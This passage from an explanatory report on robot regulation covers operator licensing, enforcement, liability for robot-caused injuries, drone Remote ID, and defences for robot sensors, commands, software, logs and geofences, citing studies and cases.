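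That is a very large effect, but it comes from 16 trainees doing part of a routine keyhole operation without a robot. Richard Satava and colleagues later tested a training course for robotic surgery in a randomised trial of about 100 participants. Those who took the course did better than those who did not, but they were tested on animal tissue. Neither trial shows how many injuries a hospital would prevent by requiring a simulator certificate.

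A practical test can identify people more likely to cause harm. In 2013 John Birkmeyer and colleagues asked surgeons to rate videos of 20 Michigan peers doing stomach operations for weight loss. Among patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, 14.5 per cent had complications, compared with 5.2 per cent for the highest-rated quarter. This supports watching people work before certifying them, but gives little support to the American drone exam, which tests only what pilots know.

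Research on driving suggests that restricting new drivers can prevent more crashes than giving drivers extra training. A 2005 review by Katharine Ker and colleagues pooled trials of extra training for people who already had a licence and found almost no effect on crashes. A 2011 review by Kelly Russell and colleagues found that crashes among 16-year-olds typically fell by about 15 per cent after governments introduced graduated licences, which restrict new drivers in riskier situations, such as late at night or with several friends in the car. The equivalent for robots would be to limit a new operator to quiet routes and low speeds, then lift the limits as its record improves.

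Results for cranes and forklifts apply better to robots that a person steers directly, such as a remotely driven lorry, than to robots that move by themselves. If supervisors of a fleet of self-moving robots have enough time to prevent 10 per cent of its accidents, training that raises the share of these they actually prevent from 40 to 80 per cent reduces total accidents by only about 4 per cent. Approval of the machine and limits on where it may go also affect the other 90 per cent.

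### Costs and barriers to entry

Licensing can cost far more than the fee. A restaurant in San Mateo County that opens 12 hours a day and hires someone at $25 an hour just to supervise its robot would spend $109,500 a year on wages. If the rule lets a manager who is already there take the training instead, the extra cost is small, but a busy manager may provide little supervision.

Authorities can keep costs down by setting stricter requirements for operators whose machines can do more damage, as Europe does with drones. San Mateo County applies this principle less, since its permit rules treat a light serving trolley and a 60-kilogram humanoid alike. The rules also require a business to protect displaced workers or pay a fee. That may be good employment policy, but it does not prevent physical injuries, and it makes the permit more expensive than the safety requirements alone would.

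Licences can also protect established companies from competition. A large robotaxi company can afford separate tests in several emirates, but a start-up may not be able to. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quotes the US transport department's chief of staff as saying the transport secretary does not want the drone rule to protect established companies.

However, having no clear rules can be worse for newcomers. Keller Cliffton, who runs the drone delivery company Zipline, said at the same industry event that investors need to know what the rules will be. A common standard also spares companies from negotiating each exemption separately. Regulators can best limit the barrier by testing whether an applicant can operate safely, without requiring a technology that only one supplier sells, and by accepting good test results from elsewhere. Dubai accepts such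 results only in part, since it asks for trials abroad and then repeats some of them, but its climate is a reason to retest.

### Enforcement and people who ignore the rules

A licence has little effect if nobody checks on its holder. San Mateo County can inspect a business on reasonable notice, which gives the business time to make sure that a supervisor is there. If leaving out the supervisor saves $109,500 a year and the county has a one-in-ten chance each year of catching the business, the fine would have to exceed about $1.1 million for the business to expect to lose money by breaking the rule. The maximum fine under Dubai's driverless-vehicle law is 50,000 dirhams, or about $13,600.

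Losing a licence harms an operator much more than a fine does. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise soon stopped running driverless cars across the country, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise's fines over its reporting of the crash came to about $2.1 million, which was very little compared with the billions General Motors had spent.

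The suspension worked quickly once officials knew what had happened, but they had depended on Cruise to tell them. Live monitoring like Abu Dhabi's would reveal some violations sooner. Surprise inspections and protection for employees who report problems would help detect violations that the data doesn't show, such as an operator falsely claiming to have a trained supervisor.

Licensing is least effective against people who intend to do harm, because they don't apply for licences. In the Massachusetts House debate, a lawmaker cited two such people, according to the Franklin Observer's *Mass. House approves `weaponized' drone bill*: a Tennessee man who had planned to bomb an electricity substation with a drone, and an Arizona teenager who had planned to use one to attack a Pride event in Phoenix.

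Authorities caught both before they could attack. If possessing an armed robot were banned, police could arrest someone who had built one without having to prove whom he meant to attack. The ban would also apply to anyone who sells armed robots openly. A licensing rule helps less. It lets police stop an unlicensed drone flight near a stadium whatever the pilot intends, but they have to find the pilot, who may be a kilometre away and whose name is not on the drone.

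## Ownership, identification and liability

When a drone falls on a pedestrian, the pilot may leave unseen. The pedestrian can get compensation only if the law makes someone responsible for the drone, she can identify that person, and that person can pay.

### Robots as property

In September 2010 two British research councils brought together experts in technology, law, the arts and social science, who wrote five principles for people who design, sell and use robots. The text first appeared online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues published it formally in 2017 as *Principles of robotics*. *Principles of robotics* treats robots as tools and products, so a human is always legally responsible for what a robot does. The fifth principle is that it should be possible to find out who that person is.

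Britain keeps a register of who is responsible for each car, but cat and dog owners don't have to register. Boden and colleagues preferred the car model for robots, because people will want to stop a dangerous robot and may want compensation from whoever is responsible for it. The register could cover every robot, or only those whose ownership isn't obvious, such as robots that roam outdoors or work in hospitals. An injured person could first approach whoever was registered as responsible, though a court could still divide the liability, for example between a designer and a user who had modified the robot.

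Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist in the group, had already argued for treating robots as property in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010). She argues that people own robots completely and determine their goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots acquire their intelligence. She also argues that describing robots as persons leads people to misplace responsibility. The title is unfortunate, because human slaves were people whom the law treated as things, and she wants robots to be things from the start.

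One objection to owning robots is that a future robot might have feelings or interests of its own. Bryson (2015), in *Clones should not be slaves*, agrees that nobody should own such a being. She concludes that manufacturers should not make one, because they will own whatever they make. To follow this advice, manufacturers must know which features to leave out. Bryson thinks they can include intelligence, in the simple sense of connecting perception to action.

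The fourth of law professor Frank Pasquale's laws of robotics, set out in Brooklyn Law School's *The New Laws of Robotics*, requires a robot always to indicate who created it, who controls it and who owns it. All three are useful because they may be different companies. If a leasing firm owns a delivery robot and a contractor supervises it, the owner's name alone won't lead an injured person to the contractor. Pasquale also expects some robots to drift from their original programming as they deal with people and other machines, and he wants their creators to build in limits on how far they can change. Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* proposes licence plates for robots and a database of their owners and operators.

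### Legal status for robots

Some people want the law to recognise robots as persons for the robots' own sake. *Do Androids Dream?* (Hubbard, 2011) argues that a computer system that requests to be treated as a person should be granted that right if it meets three conditions. It must be able to interact with its environment and engage in complex thought and communication. It must have a sense of being a self, with a plan for its life that it cares about achieving. And it must be able to live in a community with others, at least out of mutual self-interest. A factory arm fails this test, though a talking humanoid might pass parts of it. The test covers what a machine may claim for itself and leaves open who pays when a robot injures someone.

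The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) considered giving robots legal status as a way to compensate people they injure. The resolution observed that existing law works when harm can be traced to a particular person who could have foreseen and avoided it, but that there might be no such person when a robot learns and makes its own decisions. Parliament therefore asked the European Commission to study several remedies, including compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a registration number linking each robot to its fund. The last remedy listed, a long-term option only, was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. For the present, the resolution stated that a human must be responsible.

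The best argument for treating robots as electronic persons is that companies are already legal persons, although they have no minds. A robot with legal status could hold money and insurance. If ten firms had supplied its parts and software, a person it injured could claim against the robot without proving which firm had made the mistake.

A robot held liable for harm can pay only with money somebody has given it. If the owner puts 100,000 euros in its fund and it causes 2 million in harm, the victim could lose 1.9 million while the owner keeps everything else. Roman law similarly let a master whose slave injured someone hand over the slave instead of paying the damages. Insuring the owner provides the same money but leaves the owner liable for the rest of the claim. The risk of losing its fund also doesn't make a robot more careful, whereas a similar risk might make a company's managers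 more careful.

A business can already limit its liability by putting each of its robots into a separate limited company that owns little else, so refusing robots legal status doesn't entirely remove the loophole. Compulsory insurance would be necessary whether or not robots had legal status.

The idea of electronic persons lost support quickly. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against it. A group advising the Commission concluded in 2019 that existing people and organisations could be held responsible for the harm robots cause. In October 2020 Parliament itself asked for the law to make clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

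### Registration and Remote ID

People on the ground can't read a number on a drone 100 metres up, so the United States requires most drones to broadcast an identity by radio, a system called Remote ID. Owners register with the FAA and receive a number, which they must mark on the outside of the drone. Drones of 250 grams or less that people fly only for fun are exempt.

ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by a group of universities for the FAA, describes the signal, which the drone sends over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth and which contains a unique identifier, the drone's position, height and speed, and the time. If the equipment is built in, the drone also sends the position of the pilot's controls. An add-on module sends the take-off point instead, which is less helpful for finding a pilot who has walked away. Drones with neither may fly only in designated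 areas.

People nearby can pick up the signal on a compatible phone, but it doesn't contain the owner's name. Only the FAA can match the identifier to its register, and it shares the result with police and security agencies. This protects pilots from hostile neighbours, but an injured person has to go through the authorities to identify the owner. The signal travels 10 miles (16 kilometres) at most, and the United States has no single network of receivers. If the pilot takes the drone away after it falls and nobody recorded its signal, there may be no identifier to look up.

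GAO's *Drones* (2024), an audit for the US Congress, found that the local police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID. To get an owner's name, officers had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who also helped with cases such as drug smuggling. The agents typically answered within 48 hours, but ASSURE found that drone flights typically lasted less than 35 minutes. An officer with a receiver could still locate the controls and walk to them without knowing the pilot's name.

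Access has improved since then. By January 2026 the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users retrieve registration details directly, and in March it demonstrated an app to police at a conference. Another app, from the Department of Homeland Security, was expected by August 2025, but GAO was still waiting for an update on it after that date.

It is hard to tell how many drone pilots comply with Remote ID rules. As of April 2025, owners had declared Remote ID equipment for 50 per cent of about 415,000 commercial registrations and 31 per cent of about 456,000 recreational ones, or about 40 per cent overall. But some registered drones may never be flown, so the share of drones in use that comply could be different. Remote ID receivers can't measure that share either, because they detect only drones that broadcast.

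Being identifiable doesn't make every pilot obey the rules. Of 6,037 flights for which ASSURE had altitude data, 22 per cent went above 400 feet (122 metres), the usual legal ceiling. Some of those pilots may have had permission or been flying close to a tall building, where the ceiling is higher. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, a follow-up covering the period to December 2025, also found that many flights exceeded the height limits on the FAA's maps for drones. Pilots have little reason to worry about what their drones broadcast if they know that nobody is likely to look them up.

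The recorded signal may be more useful as evidence after an accident. In December 2023 a drone hit a sightseeing helicopter with three passengers in Daytona Beach, Florida. The helicopter landed safely with about $60,000 of damage. A record of the drone's path would help establish who was flying it and whether it was where it should have been. In Indianapolis a receiver captured the path of a drone that flew into a skyscraper. Such records are only good evidence if the broadcast is genuine, and someone who wants to avoid paying for damage could try to forge it.

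### One injury traced through the rules

Suppose a delivery robot knocks a woman down on the pavement and breaks her hip. The injury costs her 200,000 euros in treatment and lost earnings. A restaurant owns the robot, a contractor supervises it remotely, and a manufacturer supplied the machine and its software.

She could sue the contractor for negligence, but she would have to prove that it did not take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. If the supervisor was watching a film and had time to stop the robot, she has a good case, and the contractor normally has to pay for its employee's mistake. If the supervisor was attentive but had 40 robots to watch, her claim would depend on showing that giving one person 40 robots was unreasonable. If everyone took reasonable care, the claim fails.

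She could also sue the manufacturer under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. She would still have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the fall. If she stepped out from behind a van half a metre in front of a robot with good brakes, a court might decide that the robot was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and so not defective. For design defects, many American courts also ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which is close to asking whether it was negligent.

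Her claim would be much easier if the robot legally counted as a motor vehicle in a country such as Switzerland. There, a vehicle's keeper is roughly the person who controls it and uses it for their own purposes. The keeper has to pay for injuries caused by its operation even if nobody was careless and nothing was defective. The main exceptions are gross fault by the victim or an outsider, and events such as natural disasters. Insurance is compulsory, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. A small pavement robot may fall outside these rules, in which case her claim for the broken hip would involve a dispute about fault or defects.

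Now suppose the woman works for the restaurant and was loading the robot. In the United States, workers' compensation would pay her medical bills and part of her wages no matter who was at fault. In return, she usually can't sue her employer for negligence. She can still sue the manufacturer, as Robert Williams's family sued Litton.

This arrangement pays injured workers quickly, but it can make the wrong company pay for the injury. A restaurant that removed a robot's bumper to save space might pay only a higher insurance premium, while the manufacturer faces the lawsuit. Basing premiums on a company's own accident record restores some of its incentive to prevent accidents, though a small business has too few accidents for its record to be a reliable measure of risk. In Switzerland, accident insurance also pays first, but the worker may sue the employer for losses the insurance doesn't cover.

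Courts can divide liability among several parties, so a human mistake doesn't necessarily excuse the manufacturer. In 2019, a Tesla using its driver assistance system crashed and killed Naibel Benavides while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025, a Florida jury found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

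### New European rules and the Swiss contrast

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, so a company that sells only the program controlling a robot can be strictly liable. Courts must consider whether a product can keep learning after it is sold. The manufacturer remains responsible for updates under its control and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. If an update makes a delivery robot misjudge kerbs, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

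The woman with the broken hip would also find it easier to prove her case. Once she has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court can also presume this if a defect is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to disprove either presumption. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim from the importer. A shop may also have to pay if it can't name its supplier or another responsible company within a month, so it has a reason to keep records.

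Manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. The developer of a learned controller might use it for a failure that no test had produced. The defence should fail if any known method could have revealed the failure, even if the developer never tried that method.

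The directive does not make it easier to prove that a restaurant or contractor was negligent. The Commission had proposed a separate law on AI that would have helped with such claims, but abandoned it in 2025.

Switzerland's 1993 product liability act resembles the older European law. It mentions movable things and electricity but not software, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers programs supplied without a machine. It also lacks the EU's new presumptions. Swiss manufacturers that export to the EU face the new rules there, but customers injured in Switzerland may not benefit from them.

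Swiss law protects people well from vehicles but less well from other robots. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi can rely on keeper liability, but someone hit by a humanoid in a shop has to prove a defect or somebody's fault. Swiss employers are also liable for harm their staff cause at work, unless they prove that they took proper care, but robots don't count as staff. Extending keeper liability to robots that move among the public would close this gap without making them legal persons.

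### When liability deters

For liability to prevent accidents, the owner has to expect to pay roughly what the robot's accidents cost. Suppose a robot has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing 2 million euros in harm. The expected harm is 20,000 a year. But victims can trace the owner only half the time, and the owner has only 500,000 to pay with. The owner's expected payment is:

0.01 × 0.5 × 500,000 = 2,500 euros a year

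Suppose a safeguard costing 6,000 a year would halve the chance of an accident. It would prevent 10,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But it would reduce the owner's expected payments by only 1,250, so an owner who cares only about money won't buy it. The table shows how identification and insurance change the calculation, assuming that the insurance covers the full 2 million and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay.

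| | Owner's expected cost per year | Saved by the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Every owner traceable | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Compulsory insurance | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Both | 20,000 | 10,000 |

The safeguard saves the owner more than its cost of 6,000 only when identification and insurance are both in place. Identification makes it easier to trace owners who would otherwise disappear, while insurance helps cover damages that owners can't pay. A court could make up for untraced owners by doubling the damages against the ones it catches, but this achieves nothing when the caught owners have already run out of money.

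Insurance gives owners a reason to buy a safeguard only if the safeguard lowers the premium. If the insurer charges every owner 20,000, an owner who buys a 6,000 safeguard simply spends 6,000 more. With a new kind of robot, insurers may not know how much the safeguard reduces accidents. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots would average ten accidents a year without it and five with it. The fleet without it would still have five or fewer accidents in about 7 per cent of years by chance, so one good year is weak evidence that the safeguard works. Insurers can also inspect the robots, or make the owner pay the first part of each claim.

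Evidence from cars suggests that this problem is real. In a 2004 study, the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia analysed American states from 1970 to 1998, when many introduced compulsory insurance or limited drivers' liability to each other. They concluded that wider insurance led to more traffic deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care, and that limiting liability raised deaths by about 6 per cent. The exact figures are uncertain because it is difficult to separate these effects from other changes on American roads. Money may also matter more to the owner of a delivery robot, who, unlike a driver, has no risk of being hurt in the crash and so has less reason to be careful.

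Insurance compensates victims, whether or not it makes people more careful. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer of a car that was driving itself compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer, so the victim doesn't have to work out whether a sensor or a software update was to blame. Many countries also have a fund, paid into by insurers, that compensates victims of hit-and-run accidents. The European Parliament suggested a similar fund for robots without insurance, though such a fund doesn't deter owners who get away.

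### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, because it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can foresee and control. For example, a hospital robot might learn to save time by cutting through a waiting room, and knock over a patient there. If the manufacturer didn't program the shortcut and the hospital didn't know about it, then on Matthias's view neither can fairly be blamed, and the robot can't be responsible either.

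Critics reply that people don't need to foresee a robot's particular movement to be responsible for it. A company with a large fleet should expect some accidents every year, even if it can't say where they will happen, and it chose to run the robots knowing this. Similarly, dog owners are held responsible for bites they didn't foresee. The philosopher Sven Nyholm added in 2018 that robots usually work with people who set their goals and can stop or change the robots. In the hospital, somebody decided to let the robot revise its own routes without approval.

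These replies are convincing when one organisation makes the decisions, but less so when a developer trains the controller, another firm installs it, the hospital adjusts it and each reasonably relies on the others. Paula Boddington, in a commentary summarised in the University of Oxford's *Principles of Robotics*, points out that it can be hard to identify exactly which task a robot performs within such a system. The European Parliament suggested that the more a robot learns and the longer its training, the more responsible its trainer should be. It also wanted to separate what people taught the robot from what it learned by itself, though this may be impossible with a learned controller.

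Under strict liability, the keeper or manufacturer pays compensation without anyone having to apportion blame. This doesn't satisfy people who want to see someone punished. In 2016 the legal scholar John Danaher called this a retribution gap and warned that people might punish someone who didn't deserve it. A machine's supervisor is at obvious risk of such punishment.

Experiments suggest that people blame a robot more when it is described as autonomous. Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan asked participants to read about tasks that a person and a robot had failed to complete together, and to divide the blame between the person, the robot and the circumstances. Participants generally blamed the person most. They blamed a robot described as non-autonomous almost as little as the circumstances, but one described as autonomous almost as much as the person. This supports Bryson's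 worry that treating robots as agents moves responsibility away from people.

In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues found a different bias when they asked people about crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. If both had made a mistake, participants blamed the human more. A company could therefore benefit from calling its robot autonomous or from blaming the person who was meant to be watching it.

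Both studies asked people to judge written stories, which is much easier than weighing weeks of evidence in court. Furlough and colleagues also didn't offer the manufacturer as a choice, so some of the blame given to the autonomous robot may have been meant for the company that built it. A court would have to connect that blame to the company explicitly, since it can't collect damages from the robot.

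## Securing sensors, commands and motors

A laser scanner protects people from a driverless truck only if its readings are accurate. A remote operator controls a robot only if the robot follows that operator's commands and no one else's, and a court can hold an owner to account only if the robot's logs are genuine. Someone who can falsify readings, commands or logs can therefore defeat these safeguards without touching a fence or an emergency stop.

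Engineers have usually analysed accidents and attacks separately. Gleirscher and colleagues explain that a safety analysis multiplies the likelihood of a hazard by its severity, while a security analysis also considers who might attack, what access they have and what the owner could lose, including secrets and reputation. A performance level covers only accidental faults. Two channels that wear out independently will rarely fail in the same hour, but an intruder who can disable one may be able to disable the other soon after. Gleirscher and colleagues point to a joint standard, IEC TR 63069, which recommends setting up a security perimeter and doing the safety analysis inside it. This works only if intruders stay outside the perimeter, which is harder to ensure for a robot with a wireless link and an internet account than for an arm with neither.

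### Checking the sensors

One defence is to measure the same thing in two different ways. A joint with both an optical and a magnetic position sensor can stop when their readings disagree. This helps only if the same attack can't falsify both readings. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of research on humanoid security, describes an attack on Baidu's Apollo driving software, which combines several sensors to estimate a car's position. Researchers shifted the estimate sideways by more than 10 metres while the software continued to report normal operation.

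Software can also check whether readings make physical sense. Surve and colleagues cite one method that looks for the shadow a real object would cast in a laser scan. It was more than 94 per cent accurate and took 3 to 21 milliseconds. Another compares successive scans, with an accuracy above 98 per cent at 41 scans a second. If 2 per cent of those scans gave a wrong answer, the robot would get one about every 1.2 seconds. A designer could make the robot wait for five suspicious scans in a row before reacting, but that would take about 0.12 seconds, in which a person walking towards the robot covers 20 centimetres.

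A digital signature protects a reading after the sensor has taken it. A chip calculates a code from the reading and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If somebody changes a single digit of the reading, the check fails.

Liu, Hojjati and colleagues (2018), in *AliDrone*, used signatures to let drone operators prove that they had stayed out of no-fly zones. The difficulty is that operators own their drones and can change most of the software, so an ordinary flight record proves little. The design relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the ordinary operating system can't read or alter. It works like this:

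1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the protected part of the processor. An auditor, such as the aviation authority, registers the matching public key.
2. Before a flight, the operator asks the auditor for the no-fly zones in the area.
3. During the flight, the protected part reads the position from the GPS receiver and signs it together with the time.
4. After the flight, the operator gives the signed positions to the auditor.
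5. The auditor checks the signatures, then works out whether the drone could have entered a zone between one position and the next.

The last step uses the legal speed limit for drones, 100 miles per hour or 44.7 metres per second. To enter a zone and come out again, a drone has to fly at least from its first position to the zone's edge and from the edge to its second position. Two positions therefore clear the operator if:

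D₁ + D₂ > v × t

D₁ and D₂ are the distances from the two positions to the edge, v is the top speed and t is the time between the readings. If both positions are 30 metres from the edge, the drone would have had to fly at least 60 metres to enter and reach the second position. In one second it could fly only 44.7 metres, so it can't have entered. In two seconds it could fly 89 metres, so it might have. The auditor counts a possible entry as a failure to prove compliance, so an operator gains nothing by leaving out readings.

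The drone needs frequent position readings only near a no-fly zone. Liu and colleagues tested this by carrying the equipment in a car. On a 12-minute drive away from an airport, the system needed 14 signed positions, compared with 649 when it took one every second. On a route past 94 houses, each with its own no-fly zone, it used an average of about 1.5 per cent of the processor's capacity and 0.3 per cent of the memory.

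Those processing figures are for a 1,024-bit key, which is too short by today's standards. With a 2,048-bit key, signing two positions a second took five times as much processing, and the small computer couldn't sign five a second. Newer kinds of signature are much faster, so the slowness is due more to the prototype than to the idea of signing positions.

### What a signature cannot prove

A signature shows which key signed a reading and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the reading was true. Liu and colleagues assumed that the GPS receiver worked correctly and received genuine radio signals. They acknowledged that a dishonest owner could connect a different receiver, and the protected part would then sign false positions. Building the receiver into the drone's electronics makes it harder to swap but doesn't stop someone from sending it false signals.

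A signed camera image can still mislead a robot. For example, someone could put a photograph of an empty corridor in front of the lens, and the camera would sign the resulting image. Signing the time as well exposes an old recording, but not a scene that somebody staged a minute ago. A laser scanner could detect the photograph by measuring a flat sheet 20 centimetres away, though it couldn't detect that someone had moved a real warning sign.

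Designers can reduce the danger by choosing sensors that are hard to trick into missing a person. Anyone can stop a robot by putting a hand in its light curtain, which is a nuisance but not a danger, while making the curtain miss a person is much harder. Software that has to recognise objects gives less assurance. Surve and colleagues cite a study in which attackers hid moving pedestrians from a driving system by removing about 90 per cent of the target obstacles' points from laser scans, with a success rate of 92.7 per cent.

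### Commands, updates and attestation

To authenticate a command, the operator's console adds a code that only someone with the right key can calculate, and the robot ignores any command without a valid code. Each command also needs a sequence number or a timestamp, because otherwise someone could record a genuine order to move forward and send it again when a person is in the way. Authentication doesn't help if a thief has the console, or if the authorised operator wants to hurt someone.

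If robots accept stop commands from anyone, a prankster can halt a whole fleet, but if they require a valid cryptographic key, a robot could keep moving towards someone because the sender's key has expired. A wired emergency stop on each robot avoids both problems, because it needs no key and only someone standing next to the robot can press it.

Software needs similar protection, because a robot with an altered program may ignore every command. The manufacturer signs each update, and the robot checks the signature before installation and at every startup. The robot should also refuse old versions with known flaws, since their signatures are still valid. These checks block software the manufacturer hasn't signed, but they don't block a harmful update signed by the manufacturer or by someone who has stolen its signing key.

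Attestation lets someone outside the robot check what software it is running. As the robot starts, a protected chip takes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the software changes, of each program. Before admitting a delivery robot, a hospital can send it a random number, which the chip signs together with the fingerprints. The hospital then compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software. The random number prevents an altered robot from reusing an answer it gave before the alteration.

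*Privaros* (2020) uses attestation to let the owner of a restricted area check that a visiting delivery drone is running the programs meant to enforce the owner's rules. Software fingerprints taken at start-up can reveal changes to the core of the operating system, but not changes an intruder makes later, while the system is running. Detecting those requires continuous monitoring or protections built into the system itself. Attestation also can't show that the approved software works well. It can confirm which version of a learned controller the robot has, but it can't predict how the robot will move under that version.

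### A check in front of the motor

The last chance to block a bad command is just before it reaches the motor. A factory arm usually has a separate safety controller that can cut the power, but cheaper machines may run everything on one chip. Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025), in *CyFence*, propose a way to protect the check on such a chip even if an intruder has taken over the main control program. It has four steps:

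1. Sensor readings arrive first in the protected part of the chip, which also stores the controller's settings.
2. The ordinary controller uses them to calculate a command, such as how hard to brake.
3. The protected part checks that the command has arrived on time, and compares it with bounds calculated from a model of how the machine should behave.
4. If the command is within the bounds, it goes to the motor. If not, a recovery program in the protected part decides what to do instead.

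Longari and colleagues tested the design on a controller for a car's anti-lock brakes. They describe the extra computing as negligible, and found that the system detected altered commands sooner when they differed more from the correct ones. This is mostly desirable because large errors tend to do more damage, but an arm that misses its target by only 5 centimetres can still crush a hand. *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019) describes an earlier design that also used trusted hardware and knowledge of the machine's normal behaviour to catch false commands.

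Longari and colleagues argue against putting the whole controller in the protected part, because a larger protected program is harder to verify and each update to it would give intruders another way in. Their argument is especially strong for learned controllers, because an engineer can't find a fault by reading millions of learned numbers the way they could by reading a short program that compares a command with a limit.

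The design relies on sensor readings sent over the machine's internal network, so someone who falsifies them can still cause errors in the check. The check also has to run on time. A trusted execution environment typically prevents tampering but doesn't guarantee processor time, so an intruder who keeps the chip busy could delay the check. A separate safety controller avoids this problem but requires more hardware.

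A fixed limit also applies regardless of what the robot is doing. If the limit is 250 millimetres per second, the check blocks a command to move at 2 metres per second but allows one at 200 millimetres per second, even if the slower movement pushes a pan of boiling water off the stove. The recovery program also needs a safe action to take. Cutting the power can safely stop an arm with brakes, but it could make a humanoid on a staircase fall.

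### Logs that show tampering

After an accident, investigators can use a robot's log to check whether the supervisor pressed stop and which version of the software was running. The owner may have a motive to alter the log. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The owner could hide the change by recalculating the later fingerprints, unless the robot regularly sends its latest one to somebody independent, such as the insurer. If it does so every hour, the owner can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without being caught.

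An intruder may also try to delete events before the computer has saved them. Surve and colleagues cite a system that prevents this by sealing each event in a tamper-proof device as it happens. Someone could still destroy the device, but this is less attractive if missing records count against the owner, as missing positions do with Liu and colleagues' auditor.

### What an app may do with an arm

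Owners can also install dangerous software themselves. If robots get app stores, as phones did, people will install programs written by strangers. In *Building Secure Robot Applications*, Finnicum and King imagine an app that makes a household robot behave like a Labrador and fetch a ball. It requests permission to move around, use the arm, find the ball with the camera and bark through the speakers. It doesn't request internet access, so the owner thinks it can't send information to anyone. But the app has been using the camera to look for the owner's credit card. When nobody is home, it makes the robot pick up the telephone, dial a number and read out the card details.

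Each permission seemed reasonable for the game, but an arm can do nearly anything a hand can, so permission to use the arm lets the robot handle a telephone or a kitchen knife as well as a tennis ball. Finnicum and King point out that a robot could even reconnect a sensor that its owner had deliberately unplugged, or sabotage its own safety devices.

They suggest narrower permissions. The dog app could find a tennis ball, recognise the player without establishing their identity, move to the ball or the player, and make sounds only when the player is there. This would stop the phone call. However, these permissions depend on the robot correctly telling a tennis ball from an egg and a player from a visitor. Finnicum and King acknowledge that a robot's software can never identify its location or the people around it with certainty, and that researchers had barely tested such software against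 people trying to deceive it.

Permissions based on physical quantities don't have this problem. The system could limit the dog app to one room, half a metre per second and objects under 100 grams, and a separate controller could enforce all three without recognising anything. A small knife might still weigh less than 100 grams, so the two kinds of permission work best together.

Finnicum and King want robots to have the best affordable hardware, with flexible software to enforce privacy. They contrast this with the computer scientist Jason O'Kane's proposal to weaken sensors deliberately so that a robot can't gather too much information. Their approach makes robots more useful, but weak hardware has a considerable advantage for physical safety, because no app can make a small motor push beyond its physical limit.

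### Geofences

A geofence is a boundary in a drone's software that keeps it out of an area such as an airport. The drone needs its true position and an up-to-date map, but it doesn't have to recognise anything. In a trial by Vodafone (2019), engineers in London set up a geofence in Spain and controlled it over the mobile network. When a drone entered the outer ring, its operator and the zone's manager received a warning. If the drone flew on into the next ring, the system forced it to hover.

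The rings have to be wide enough for the drone to stop. A drone flying at 15 metres per second that responds after half a second and then slows by 5 metres per second every second travels 30 metres before it hovers. If its measured position is off by 10 metres, the ring should be at least 40 metres wide.

DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, used to block flights near American airports and other sensitive sites. In January 2025 it replaced the blocks with warnings that pilots can dismiss, after a similar change in several European countries. The company said the change matched the rules, which make the pilot responsible, and that Remote ID now helped authorities enforce them. The blocks had also delayed authorised users, such as rescue teams, who first had to unlock their drones.

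Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the change because many pilots know little about airspace restrictions. His criticism is reasonable, because a geofence is an engineering control, while a warning works only if the pilot reads and obeys it. Four days before the announcement, a drone hit a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. A geofence might not have prevented the collision, because the airspace was closed temporarily and the drone's map would have needed to include the closure. Geofences also do little to stop people who build their own drones or alter the software, but most pilots who stray near an airport do neither.

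### Tests of three consumer robots

Many of these defences are standard on phones and laptops. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested whether three robots sold to the public had them. Starting with only each product's name, an AI program under human supervision helped find 38 flaws.

| Robot | Flaws | What an intruder could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 9 | The mower itself, and commands to any of the 267 mowers connected at the time |
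| Hypershell powered exoskeleton, which helps people walk | 12 | Commands to the motors on the wearer's legs, and owners' personal data |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 | Movement, software, and the suction that holds the robot to the glass |

The exoskeleton and the window cleaner accepted commands from any device in radio range, up to about 70 metres for the window cleaner, without checking the sender. The lawnmowers all used the same login details, so a weakness in one exposed the others. A separate key for each mower would have limited the damage.

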